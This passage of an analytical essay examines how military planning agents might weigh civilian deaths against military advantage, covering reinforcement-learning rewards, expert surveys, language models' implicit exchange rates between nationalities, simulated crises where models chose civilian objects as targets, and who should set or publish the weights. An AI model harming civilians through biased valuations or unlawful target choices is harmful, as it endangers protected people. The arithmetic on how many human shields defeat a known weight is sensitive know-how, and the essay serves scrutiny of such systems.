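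The ranking was different in the second world, a building with four rooms where the agent collects three kinds of object. The researchers needed 64 weight settings for each scoring method. The weighted sum found more solutions than the Chebyshev score, 14 to 11 according to the paper's text and 12 to 9 according to its results table. Most of each method's 64 runs therefore led to a policy that another run had already found, or to nothing useful. Nobody knows the true front in this world, so the researchers could not tell how many trade-offs both methods missed. They could not run Pareto Q-learning because its tables grow too large.

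That last failure matters most for military planning, because the method that handled the dents best did not scale to a building with four rooms, and a simulated village with two squads is much larger. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that their algorithm found every best trade-off in a standard toy problem and also worked on robots with more than 20 controls, so scale is not a permanent barrier. But designers still have to repeat the training for each setting of the limits.

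Another difficulty is that the number of possible weight settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. For advantage, civilian harm and own losses, a few dozen settings may be enough. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis that listed about seventeen objectives for buying a single tank. Varying seventeen weights that add up to 1 in steps of 0.1 would give more than five million settings, each requiring its own training run. A designer who separates deaths from injuries, homes from hospitals and the force's own soldiers from allied ones soon has many more than three objectives. No commander can compare thousands of plans, so some objectives then have to be combined before anybody sees the options.

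## Can the weights be learned from expert judgments?

A designer who does not want to choose wC could ask experts to judge attacks, then calculate the weight that their judgments imply. Two families of methods do this. In preference learning, people compare pairs of options, and an algorithm searches for the reward that best predicts their choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm searches for a reward under which a skilled person's actions would have been the best available.

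Preference learning usually allows for wavering, so a higher score only makes a plan more likely to win a comparison:

probability of choosing A over Z = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β·(score of A − score of Z)))

A large β means the judges nearly always pick the higher-scoring plan, and a β of zero means they choose at random.

Suppose ten officers compare plan A (an advantage of 10 and 12 expected civilian deaths) with plan Z (an advantage of 2 and no deaths), and three choose A. They then compare plan Z with plan D, which has an advantage of 10 and 4 expected deaths, and nine choose D. The votes give two equations:

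β·(8 − 12·wC) = ln(3/7) = −0.85

β·(8 − 4·wC) = ln(9) = 2.20

The solution is β ≈ 0.46 and wC ≈ 0.82. But ten officers who each apply a fixed weight consistently would cast the same votes if three had a weight of 0.5, six a weight of 1 and one a weight of 3. None of them would have the fitted weight of 0.82. An agent trained on it would refuse some attacks that the three officers with the lowest weight would order, and it would order some that the other seven would refuse.

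The method therefore needs judges who roughly agree and comparisons that cover the situations the agent will meet. The officers in the example never judged an outcome with more than 12 deaths, so their votes can't show whether they regard 120 deaths as ten times as bad as 12, which a weighted sum would assume.

In inverse reinforcement learning, many rewards can also explain the same conduct. A reward of zero for everything fits any record, since it makes all actions equally good, so the designer has to add assumptions to get a single answer. Records of real operations can also make it impossible to tell the weights apart. If every night raid in the files spared both civilians and soldiers, the commander's habit of attacking at night fits a high wC, a high wL or both.

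### How far experts agree

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that is the most direct test of whether suitable judges exist. A Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives detailed figures.

The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 Americans with neither background. About 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry. The officers had served 17 years on average, and 62% had combat experience.

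Each participant read about two attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small air base. The text stated that no less harmful method would gain the same advantage, which separated proportionality from the duty to take precautions. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then answer in one of four ways:

- The attack is permitted only if it endangers no civilian lives.
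- It is permitted at almost any cost in civilian lives.
- It is permitted if the number of civilians killed does not exceed a figure, which the participant fills in.
- The participant cannot give a reasoned answer.

To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the two attacks and whether the attack had already happened. Before asking for a limit, they also told some participants that the attack would kill 30 civilians and asked whether it was permissible.

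The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract. Most of them gave a specific figure rather than answering "zero" or "any number", while the laypeople divided fairly evenly among the three answers. The experts also allowed more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires. The laypeople's answers for the two targets showed no statistically significant difference.

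But the limits varied enormously. The table shows the median limit and the range of the middle half of the answers, for participants who gave a figure.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

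If the headquarters is worth 100 points, a limit of 125 deaths implies wC = 0.8. Among academics who gave a figure, the middle half of the weights then runs from 0.2 to 2, a tenfold range. The table leaves out everyone who chose an extreme answer. A participant who would accept no civilian deaths has a weight too high to calculate, and one who would accept almost any number has a weight close to zero.

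Averaging the officers' answers doesn't solve the problem. Their mean limit for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths, because a few of them gave huge figures. If the headquarters is worth 100 points, using the median limit gives a weight of 2, while using the mean gives a weight of less than 0.01. A designer who bases the weight on "the average officer" therefore has to say whether that means the median or the mean.

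The weights also depend on which experts the designer consults. An attack on the headquarters with 60 expected deaths would exceed the median officer's limit but not the median academic's, so the designer could get either verdict by choosing the panel.

Statman and colleagues proposed a practical test of agreement, that the middle half of a group's answers should span no more than the group's median. None of the expert groups passed it for either target, even when the researchers separated Americans from the rest. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of span to median of 1.15 for the headquarters. American officers did worst, with 5.43. The middle half of their answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers.

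Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience made a real difference. Nationality did, although American and Israeli officers learn the same rule. The researchers suggest that the Americans' answers varied more partly because people become less sensitive to differences as quantities grow, and the Americans tended to name larger numbers. This doesn't explain why their numbers were larger in the first place.

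The figure of 30 influenced the academics and the laypeople, and the order of the attacks influenced the academics. The researchers found no such effects among the officers. This offers some reassurance to those who fear that a cut-off value distorts an officer's legal judgment, but the figure did not come from a superior, and a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

### What the disagreement is about

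One of the researchers, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, described the result in terms close to those of the weighted sum. He had hoped that experts would supply the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," he said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

The experiment can't show whether the experts disagree about the coefficient or about the value of the target. A limit of 500 deaths could come from somebody who gives a civilian life little weight or from somebody who thinks destroying the headquarters would end the war. If wC is constant, it cancels out when we compare one person's limits for two targets, so a participant who allows 120 deaths for the headquarters and 40 for the air base regards the headquarters as three times as valuable. Asking many people for several such limits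 would show how much of the disagreement concerns military value. More information about the target might reduce that part of the disagreement.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responds to the findings in the same Hebrew report, attributes them to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and different estimates of the advantage. He would express the advantage as lives saved wherever possible, including enemy lives. He also suggests reversing the roles and asking how many of our own civilians we would consider it acceptable for an enemy to kill for a similar gain.

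Measuring M in lives saved would give it a unit, but many of those lives would be soldiers', so the designer would still need an exchange rate between soldiers' and civilians' lives. Reversing the roles is easier to build into a questionnaire. It might lower the limits, but there is no obvious reason it would bring the experts closer to agreement.

Another respondent, the lawyer Amichai Cohen, thinks that anyone looking for a number misreads the law. He thinks the rule protects civilians mainly through the duties to take precautions before an attack and to investigate afterwards. He points out that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted somebody of breaching the rule, the attacker had also failed to take precautions. No court has convicted anybody merely because the number of deaths was excessive.

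Court judgments are the most obvious alternative to a questionnaire as a source of training data. If Cohen is right, they contain almost no cases in which the attacker did everything properly except balance civilian harm against military advantage. An algorithm trained on them would mostly learn to recognise missing precautions.

Experts still agree when the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the military value. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan do not conclude that states should drop the rule, and they suggest that its drafters may have had only the enormous cases in mind. For doubtful cases, they consider a policy of holding back, except perhaps in a war that threatens a state's existence. A designer could use the clear cases as training examples, but many different sets of weights would fit all of them. The doubtful cases would narrow the range, but experts give contradictory answers about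 them.

In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that disagreement on this scale undermines the rule as practical guidance. They turn to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides, and good character is hard to express as a reward.

An earlier experiment is a little more encouraging. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* tested 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings and found that their judgments responded to the facts that ought to matter. But the experts in the later study also responded to the right facts. A person can consistently allow more deaths for a more valuable target and still use a weight ten times higher than a colleague's.

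### Fifty-four situations

The two Q-learning models by Maathuis avoid the disagreement by starting from one set of expert rules. They describe an attack by four grades:

| Feature | Possible grades |
|---|---|
| Civilian injury | low, medium, high |
| Civilian death | low, medium, high |
| Damage to civilian objects | yes, no |
| Military advantage | low, medium, high |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 situations. The rules classify the attack in each one as proportional or disproportional. The agent receives a situation drawn at random, chooses one of the two answers, and gains 10 points if its answer matches the rules or loses 10 if it doesn't.

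Q-learning stores an estimated value for each answer in each situation. Here there are 108 values, which all start at zero. After each answer, the agent moves that answer's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received plus a discounted estimate of future rewards. The first correct answer therefore raises a value from 0 to 1. The next situation is random whatever the agent answers, so future rewards add the same amount to both answers' values on average. After enough practice, the correct answer's value settles about 20 points above the wrong answer's.

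The Q-learning agent matched the rules in all 54 situations. In a companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis tried two other algorithms on the same situations and rewards. PPO, which adjusts the probability of each answer in small steps, also reached 100%. SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but learns from the action it takes next, reached about 44%.

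These rewards contain no exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage. The designer's rules set the trade-off, and the reward depends only on whether the agent reproduces them. The agent would earn the same 10 points if the rules allowed any number of deaths for a medium advantage. The scores therefore measure how well each algorithm memorised a table. Every test situation had also appeared in training, so the scores don't show how an agent would handle a case the rules don't cover.

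Memorising the table isn't hard, either. Under the rules, 34 of the 54 situations are proportional, so a program that always answered "proportional" would score 63%, and a coin toss would average 50%. If the companion paper used the same table, as its identical situations suggest, SARSA did worse than both.

Maathuis attributes SARSA's result to limited exploration and to errors from learning on its own estimates, but the reported rewards suggest a different cause. SARSA's average total settled at about +48 per episode, yet an agent that is right 44% of the time loses an average of 1.2 points per answer (4.4 − 5.6), so its total should be negative however long the episode lasts. Perhaps the test did not use the policy that earned the rewards. Whatever the cause, the result is poor evidence that SARSA is unsuited to legal judgments.

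Maathuis also trained each model on a second version of the rules, in which psychological harm counts towards the injury grade. Under these rules, 32 of the 54 situations are proportional, down from 34. Q-learning and PPO again reached 100%, while SARSA fell to 41%, below the 59% it would have scored by always answering "proportional". The algorithms had no part in the decision to count psychological harm, which changed at least two verdicts.

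In a third paper, *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis searched for the table by imitating evolution. Each candidate is a list of 54 answers. The program scores each of 50 to 100 candidates by how many of its answers match the rules, combines the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. In the version without psychological harm, it found the whole table after 120 generations. With psychological harm, the best candidate matched 52 of the 54 situations after 250 generations.

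Rule complexity cannot explain why one search was slower, although Maathuis says it does. The score counts each of the 54 answers separately, so every possible table is equally hard to find from a random start. The two runs must have differed by luck or in their settings. Copying the rules once would have produced the table, but the search compared between 6,000 and 12,000 candidates with the rules before finding it.

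### What would count as learning the rate

A more informative test would hold out ten of the 54 verdicts during training. The Q-learning agent would have no basis for predicting them, because it learns the values for each situation separately. A weighted sum could predict them, because it applies the same few weights to every situation. If no set of weights reproduced the table, the designer would know that the experts' rule was not a weighted sum, and could see from the errors where it departs from one.

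Even then, the weights would only relate grades to each other and wouldn't convert deaths into points. Somebody would still have to decide whether 60 deaths count as "medium" or "high" harm, and whether the enemy's main headquarters is a "high" advantage. Statman's participants would probably have filled in many of the middle rows differently.

The equal-sized rewards of +10 and −10 do contain one exchange rate, since they make wrongly approving an attack exactly as bad as wrongly refusing one. This has no effect when the rules give a definite verdict, because the agent can avoid both mistakes, but it matters when the experts are split.

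Suppose 30% of a panel call an attack disproportional, and the agent earns 10 points for agreeing with a randomly chosen member and loses 10 for disagreeing. Approving the attack earns 4 points on average and refusing it loses 4, so the agent approves. If the designer raises the penalty for a wrong approval from 10 to 100, approving loses 23 points on average while refusing still loses 4, so the agent refuses. At that penalty it approves only if fewer than about 15% of the panel object. The ICRC commentary's preference for civilians in doubtful cases would support a larger penalty for wrong approvals, but not any particular size. So even if the experts' verdicts are learned from data, the designer still chooses by hand how much their disagreement counts.

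Other researchers write out the legal test instead of training a model on verdicts. Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers (2022) modelled the proportionality analysis for decision-support systems, which leave the decision to a human. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers later proposed a control framework meant to keep an autonomous military device within the law on targeting. They set out the tests and variables a hypothetical system would need.

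Software of this kind is easier to inspect than a trained agent, because a lawyer can read the rule. But somebody still has to supply the expected harm, the military advantage and the point at which the harm becomes excessive compared with the advantage. Two commanders who entered limits of 50 and 125 deaths for the same headquarters would get opposite verdicts on an attack expected to kill 60, even if the software worked correctly.

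### Rates that nobody taught

Replacing the expert panel with a language model may introduce exchange rates between military advantage, civilian harm and own losses that no designer chose. The model could grade thousands of simulated attacks in a day, and its grades would be more consistent than those of 234 officers, but consistent grades can still be wrong.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such rates in language models. They repeatedly asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a score to each outcome with a method similar to the one used on the ten officers above. Some outcomes involved saving different numbers of people from different countries. From the scores, they calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

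A rate like that would be unacceptable in targeting. Most of the disputes about wC have no agreed answer, but several of the Quebec experts held that a civilian's life counts the same whichever side they are on, so the correct rate between two civilians of different nationality is 1.

But the figure of ten may exaggerate what the model would do. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's score for saved lives rises with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose the scores for two nationalities are 0.1·ln(N) and 0.1·ln(N) + 0.23, where N is the number of lives. The gap of 0.23 then equals a tenfold difference in lives. If the model responded ten times more strongly to the number of lives, so that the scores were ln(N) and ln(N) + 0.23, the same gap would equal a difference of only 26%. A large exchange rate can therefore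 come from a slight preference between nationalities combined with near indifference to numbers, and for a military planner the indifference to numbers would be the more dangerous fault.

The method also forces the model to choose between two outcomes, even if it would call them equal if given that option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express in surveys change considerably with the format of the question. A rate that disappears when somebody rewords the question is not a stable weight, but a staff that used only one wording would still be applying it.

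*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* comes closer to military planning because it has language models choose targets. It ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and recorded the civilian casualties associated with each target they chose. The average was 28.4 for LLaMA 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. All three models also chose some civilian objects as targets, which no weighting of military advantage against civilian harm could make lawful.

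Across the models, average casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This could mean that wC fell, or that wC stayed constant while the targets became more valuable as the crisis grew worse. We cannot tell which from the casualty figures alone, and the answers of Statman's participants have the same ambiguity. Researchers could resolve it by offering a model the same target with the same forecast at the beginning and end of a crisis in which nothing relevant to the target's value had changed.

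Developers have released newer models since these three, so the figures do not describe what a staff would use today. The differences between the three still matter, because choosing one over another would have changed the expected toll by more than half, even if nobody had discussed a weight. Before using any model to grade attacks, a staff can at least check for the clearest error. It can submit the same strike several times, changing only the nationality of the people near the target, and reject the model if the grade changes.

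## Who would set the exchange rates?

Experts, voters and language models can all supply weights for civilian deaths (wC) and own losses (wL), but someone with authority still has to adopt them. Legislators, ministers, commanders and lawyers already share control over targeting. Fixed weights would shift some of that control to whoever chose them.

### From the legislature to the attack

Legislatures rarely decide on individual strikes, but they can regulate the people who plan them. The US Congress requires a yearly report on civilian casualties. According to *Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (Finkelstein, 2025), Congress also created a centre for reducing civilian harm by statute in 2022. If Congress wrote wC into law, elected representatives would have debated it in public, which would answer the complaint that engineers set it. But the executive could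 obey the law and still defeat its purpose by giving targets higher scores for military advantage (M).

Officials also cut the centre from 40 staff to nine, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The centre's former head of civilian harm assessments said officials kept the nine mostly so that they could claim to be following the law.

Presidents and ministers set the rules of engagement and personally approve some strikes, as Rumsfeld or Bush had to do in 2003 for strikes expected to kill 30 civilians. *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake's legal study of how to weigh harm to children, cites Australian doctrine that requires national approval when a strike could have adverse political effects. A minister who fixed the weight wC would influence every strike, including the many that never reach the ministry. A new weight changes the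 ranking of every plan at once, without officers first having to interpret it as they do new rules of engagement.

A theatre commander, who runs a campaign across a region, knows the war better than a minister does. McChrystal's 2009 directive in Afghanistan shows that commanders at this level can already tighten the limits on air strikes. But if every theatre had its own wC, a civilian in one country would count for more than a civilian in another. The experts at the ICRC meeting in Quebec generally opposed that, and expected the military advantage to vary with context instead. A theatre commander is therefore better placed to set the value of a target, such as a bridge, than the value of a civilian's life.

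Lawyers advise commanders, and a determined objection can stop a strike, as one did when the Predator found Mullah Omar. Some lawyers would welcome a number. Provost and Wijenayake quote Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, who complained that the proportionality rule does not supply "the exchange rate" and that he needed thresholds to instruct soldiers. But a lawyer who set wC would no longer be an independent check on it. A safer role for the lawyer would be to set only a minimum for wC, below which the agent would approve attacks that any reasonable commander would call excessive.

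Engineers and contractors have no authority over targeting, yet whoever writes a prototype's reward sets the exchange rates. Devitt (2022) warns that AI will amplify whatever values its builders prioritise. If they spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and little on protected buildings, it will overlook the buildings. No choice of wC would correct that, because the agent's forecast would omit the people inside.

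The commander of the attack has the legal duty to judge whether it is proportionate and the best view of the circumstances. But if the commander also chooses wC, the weight on civilian harm, after studying the target, the score adds nothing, because the commander could pick a weight to support any verdict.

Several people could share the task. A minister could approve a range for wC, the theatre commander could write the rules for scoring M, lawyers could reject values below a minimum, and engineers could record every change. Each would need to see the others' choices.

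### A decision made before there is an attack

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon" an attack. If officials fix wC in March and the agent plans a strike in September, the officials made their choice without a target, a forecast or a map of the neighbourhood. The United Kingdom declared, on ratifying the protocol, that planners have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. For the strike, that time is September, but in March the officials had information only about the kinds of attack they expected.

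States could treat the weight as part of the rules of engagement, which would leave the attack commander responsible for each strike. Or they could treat the people who chose the weight as planners of every attack the agent proposes. That would be a very broad reading of the article, since an engineer might become a planner of thousands of attacks without knowing about any of them.

Perhaps none of these people meets Devitt's conditions for moral blame. A blameworthy person must know the situation, be able to intervene and act freely. An officer who sees one score and has two minutes to approve it may not meet the first two conditions. The official who chose the weight knew nothing about the particular strike. Devitt expects the public to blame the operator anyway, while the people who create and maintain the system face little accountability. She bases this on earlier cases and theory, and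 does not test it.

But choosing a weight can itself be reckless. Suppose testers show an official that at wC = 0.1 the agent accepts 90 expected deaths for 10 points of advantage, and the official adopts that weight. The official foresaw the kind of harm that followed, though not where it would occur. Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, argues that armies often treat deaths as accidents when their own standing rules and procedures made them likely. Deaths that an agent accepts because of its weight would be of that kind.

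Several people could share the responsibility, depending on the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|
| An engineer typed 0.05 instead of 0.5 | The engineer, and testers who should have tried cases with known answers |
| A minister approved 0.05 after seeing the tests | The minister, and the lawyer who let the figure pass |
| The weight suited the start of the war, but strikes have since cut off most of a city's water | The officer in charge of updating the reward, if anybody has that job |
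| A commander ordered the plan on its score alone | The commander, and whoever wrote a procedure that hid the forecast |

Few of the people who set the rates would be criminally liable, because the Rome Statute requires the attacker to know that the harm would be clearly excessive. The state would find it harder to avoid liability, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whoever set the rates.

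### Reviewing a weight as if it were a weapon

If the Article 36 duty to review new weapons covers planning software, reviewers could start with cases that lawyers agree on, such as the ammunition dump and the town in the Canadian guidance.

Suppose attacking the dump is worth 10 points and kills one farmer, while destroying the town is worth 3 points and kills 2,000 people. The agent correctly attacks the dump and spares the town at any civilian-harm weight wC between 0.0015 and 10. The highest of these weights is more than 6,000 times the lowest, so a review based on clear cases would catch little besides typing errors and absurd policies. Closer cases would narrow the range, but reviewers would then disagree about the right answers.

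Time also limits legal review. The United States reviews its weapons although the protocol does not bind it. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo doesn't cover planning agents. The same deadline for them would leave enough time to read a reward with three weights, but perhaps not to learn how an agent trained on it behaves.

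The same memo forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A similar rule for planning agents would have to count a new weight as a material change, because a new weight alone can switch the agent from plan Z to plan A.

### Does a child count for more?

Whoever sets the weights also has to decide whether C is a plain count, as several of the Quebec experts would have it. Provost and Wijenayake argue instead that the law already requires attackers to give more weight to children when they know, or could reasonably know, that children are present. The designer would write

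C = adults + k·children

with k above 1. In their example, a drone has found the leader of an armed group in a house with seven other people, whom the planners must presume to be civilians. Six of the seven turn out to be children under ten at a birthday party. Suppose the leader is worth 5 points and wC = 0.5. With k = 1, the strike scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. With k = 2, C rises to 13 and the strike scores −1.5. Provost and Wijenayake do not propose a value for k.

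Their legal argument starts from the special protection that the Geneva Conventions and the protocol give children, such as evacuation from besieged areas. They add that courts and armies already weigh some buildings more heavily than others. For instance, a trial chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the symbolic value of the Old Bridge of Mostar into account. They also interviewed ten current and former members of five armed forces, none of whom seemed indifferent to the presence of children. A former Israeli military lawyer described a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, though they note that the war in Gaza has changed Israeli practice.

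Ten interviews can't establish what armies generally do, and the soldiers' concern could be moral or political without reflecting a legal duty. Some of the Quebec experts feared that giving some lives extra weight would lead to others being given less. Provost and Wijenayake reply that the law forbids only adverse distinctions, and that a higher weight for children doesn't reduce the weight given to adults but only increases the number of attacks that commanders would have to reconsider.

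That reply works for a test of one attack, provided the weight on adults stays where it was. It fails when an agent ranks plans. Suppose two plans have the same military advantage and the same own losses:

| Plan | Adults killed | Children killed | C with k = 1 | C with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With k = 1 the agent chooses plan P, and with k = 2 it chooses plan Q, so five adults die instead of three children. Some people would defend that choice, but they would have to accept that it harms the adults. A designer who wants only the stricter test could use k = 2 to exclude attacks and a plain count to rank those that remain.

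Planners also have to recognise a child. In February 2010, analysts watching three pickup trucks through a drone's camera in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, reported one or two children. The drone's crew reacted angrily. After the ground commander asked whether they meant toddlers or teenagers, the analysts changed the word to "adolescents". One of them thought an adolescent could be as young as seven. The crew passed the order to two helicopters without mentioning possible children. The attack killed between 16 and 23 people, and a military investigation concluded that everyone in the trucks was a civilian. With a high k, the word "child" would decide whether a strike went ahead, which would put more pressure on the analyst choosing whether to use it.

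### Nationality and presumed support

The case against counting nationality or sympathy for the enemy is much stronger. The first Geneva Convention forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, religion or political opinions in the care of the wounded, and lawyers commonly read the rule as a general principle. Provost and Wijenayake describe Kasher and Yadlin's ranking of citizens, soldiers and foreigners as moral theory that does not reflect existing law.

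Planners can still introduce such distinctions by reclassifying people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all "military-age males" in a strike zone as combatants, which gave their deaths a weight of zero regardless of the official wC. The 2023 revision of the US Law of War Manual says that being a male of military age is not enough to make somebody a target.

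They could also enter through the reasons for choosing the weight. If wC includes the military disadvantage of turning the population against the force, civilians whose deaths cause little outrage will count for less, and outrage may depend on nationality or politics. That is another reason to keep the effect on later operations out of wC.

### What the United States has in place

*New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Lieber Institute, 2023) describes how the Pentagon's December 2023 instruction gives many officials duties to reduce civilian harm. A committee with three senior chairs oversees the policy, combatant commanders build it into their plans, and commanders at all levels are responsible for reducing the risk. Staffs must also assess harm after operations and give an upper and a lower estimate when they can't settle on one figure. None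 of the duties the article describes is to say how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.

In early 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of the combatant commands whether to cut the programme's staff by 65%, reduce it to a small office or abolish it. Nine chose the 65% cut and the other two asked for no cuts, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but the Army's leadership called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

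Hegseth cut the civilian protection programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's staff for this work fell from 16 to one. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A defence official told The Intercept that Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, offers a "better layer of protection". In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 posts and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff.

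The cuts matter for any future weight because these people could check the forecasts it multiplies. Some of them also argued against proposed strikes. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early reports on the investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence. If the planners did not know the building was a school, a higher weight on children would not have prevented the strike.

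The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) report to Congress of August 2026, *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, still describes the 2023 instruction as the basis for its assessments. It attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen. The deadliest, at the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while its text reverses the two numbers. The table is consistent with the totals. Fifteen other incidents in Yemen were still under assessment.

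These figures can't show an exchange rate, because the department publishes neither the deaths that planners expected nor the value they put on the targets. The department also makes corrections years late, and the same report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq and one from a strike in Somalia, both in 2018. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the total leaves out everybody killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The department assessed that its operations in that region had caused no civilian casualties.

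### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone having to approve the strike. In November 2026 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on such weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

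Delegates chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus. The ICRC regretted the result. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

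Even a strict treaty of this kind might not cover an agent that proposes plans for an officer to approve. The ICRC's general position on decision-support systems is that AI should help human decision-makers, not replace them. That position would allow a weighted sum that ranks plans, but it fits badly with a weight that determines which plans the officer sees. An agent that sent its plans straight to a weapon would be much closer to the subject of the talks.

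### Publishing the weights

A published weight would let lawyers, voters and allies object before anyone died because of it. Otherwise, they may learn of a policy years later. A Dutch air strike in Iraq in 2015 ignited a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians, but the public did not learn that the Netherlands was responsible until 2019. The disclosure caused a national scandal, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. The Netherlands and the United States later founded a group in which allies compare ways of reducing civilian harm. The United States did not attend when the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026.

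Allies also have reasons to keep quiet. The coalition against Islamic State attributes every civilian death to joint action and doesn't say which country caused it. This protects each member from blame. If a member published its weight, it would also prevent outsiders from comparing that weight with the country's conduct.

The main argument for keeping the rates secret is that an enemy who knew them could calculate how many civilians to keep beside a rocket launcher. At wC = 0.5, 21 civilians would protect a launcher worth 10 points. An enemy who wanted to use civilian deaths as propaganda could keep 19 there instead, and the strike would score 0.5 and go ahead.

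Keeping the weight secret gives less protection than this suggests. Finkelstein expects future enemies to use human shields on an unprecedented scale and cites Hamas, which has placed military targets among civilians without any published weight. An enemy who knew the weight would still need the launcher's score to work out how many civilians to place there. Secrecy could also put 15 more people in danger, because an enemy who knows only that wC is between 0.5 and 2 might place 21 civilians there to be safe, when 6 would be enough at a weight of 2.

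Under Article 51 of the protocol, one side's use of human shields doesn't release the other side from its duties to civilians. This is a reason not to give shields a lower weight, though an army might be tempted to do so to remove the incentive to use them.

Governments could publish the method and the range of weights, and show the exact weights to a parliamentary committee and to allies who share the software. The commander who uses the agent also needs the exact weights. Devitt cites an argument that responsible commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use, and it is hard to see how they could understand a planning agent whose exchange rates are hidden from them.

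### Letting the commander choose from the front

A staff can postpone choosing a rate by showing the commander the plans on the Pareto front, such as A, B and Z, without combining their figures into one score. The person whom Article 57 addresses then makes the judgment at the right time, with the forecast in view, and there is no preset weight for an enemy to learn.

The method suits planned strikes better than the defence of troops under fire, when a commander may have no time to compare plans. It also leaves many decisions to the designer. The front depends on the scores for M and on which harms the simulator includes. If it contains 60 plans, somebody has to pick the few that fit on a screen. People offered three options often favour the middle one, and a designer could make plan A, with 12 expected deaths, the middle option by replacing plan Z with one that has 20 expected deaths.

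It is an open question whether officers would judge the plans or defer to the system, and the available evidence is only indirect. The officers in Statman's experiment showed no sign of following a stray figure in a questionnaire, but they would give more weight to a recommendation from a system with access to secret intelligence. Gersten's superior approved every strike that Gersten referred upwards, so human approval can become a formality even without software. The drone crew in Uruzgan made the opposite mistake and resisted a correct warning.

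Provost and Wijenayake give another reason to expect deference. They cite research showing that once experts share a system of measurement, even they stop noticing the choices behind it. They argue that software that automates proportionality hides those choices even more. An officer who has worked with the same scores for M for two years may stop asking who assigned them.

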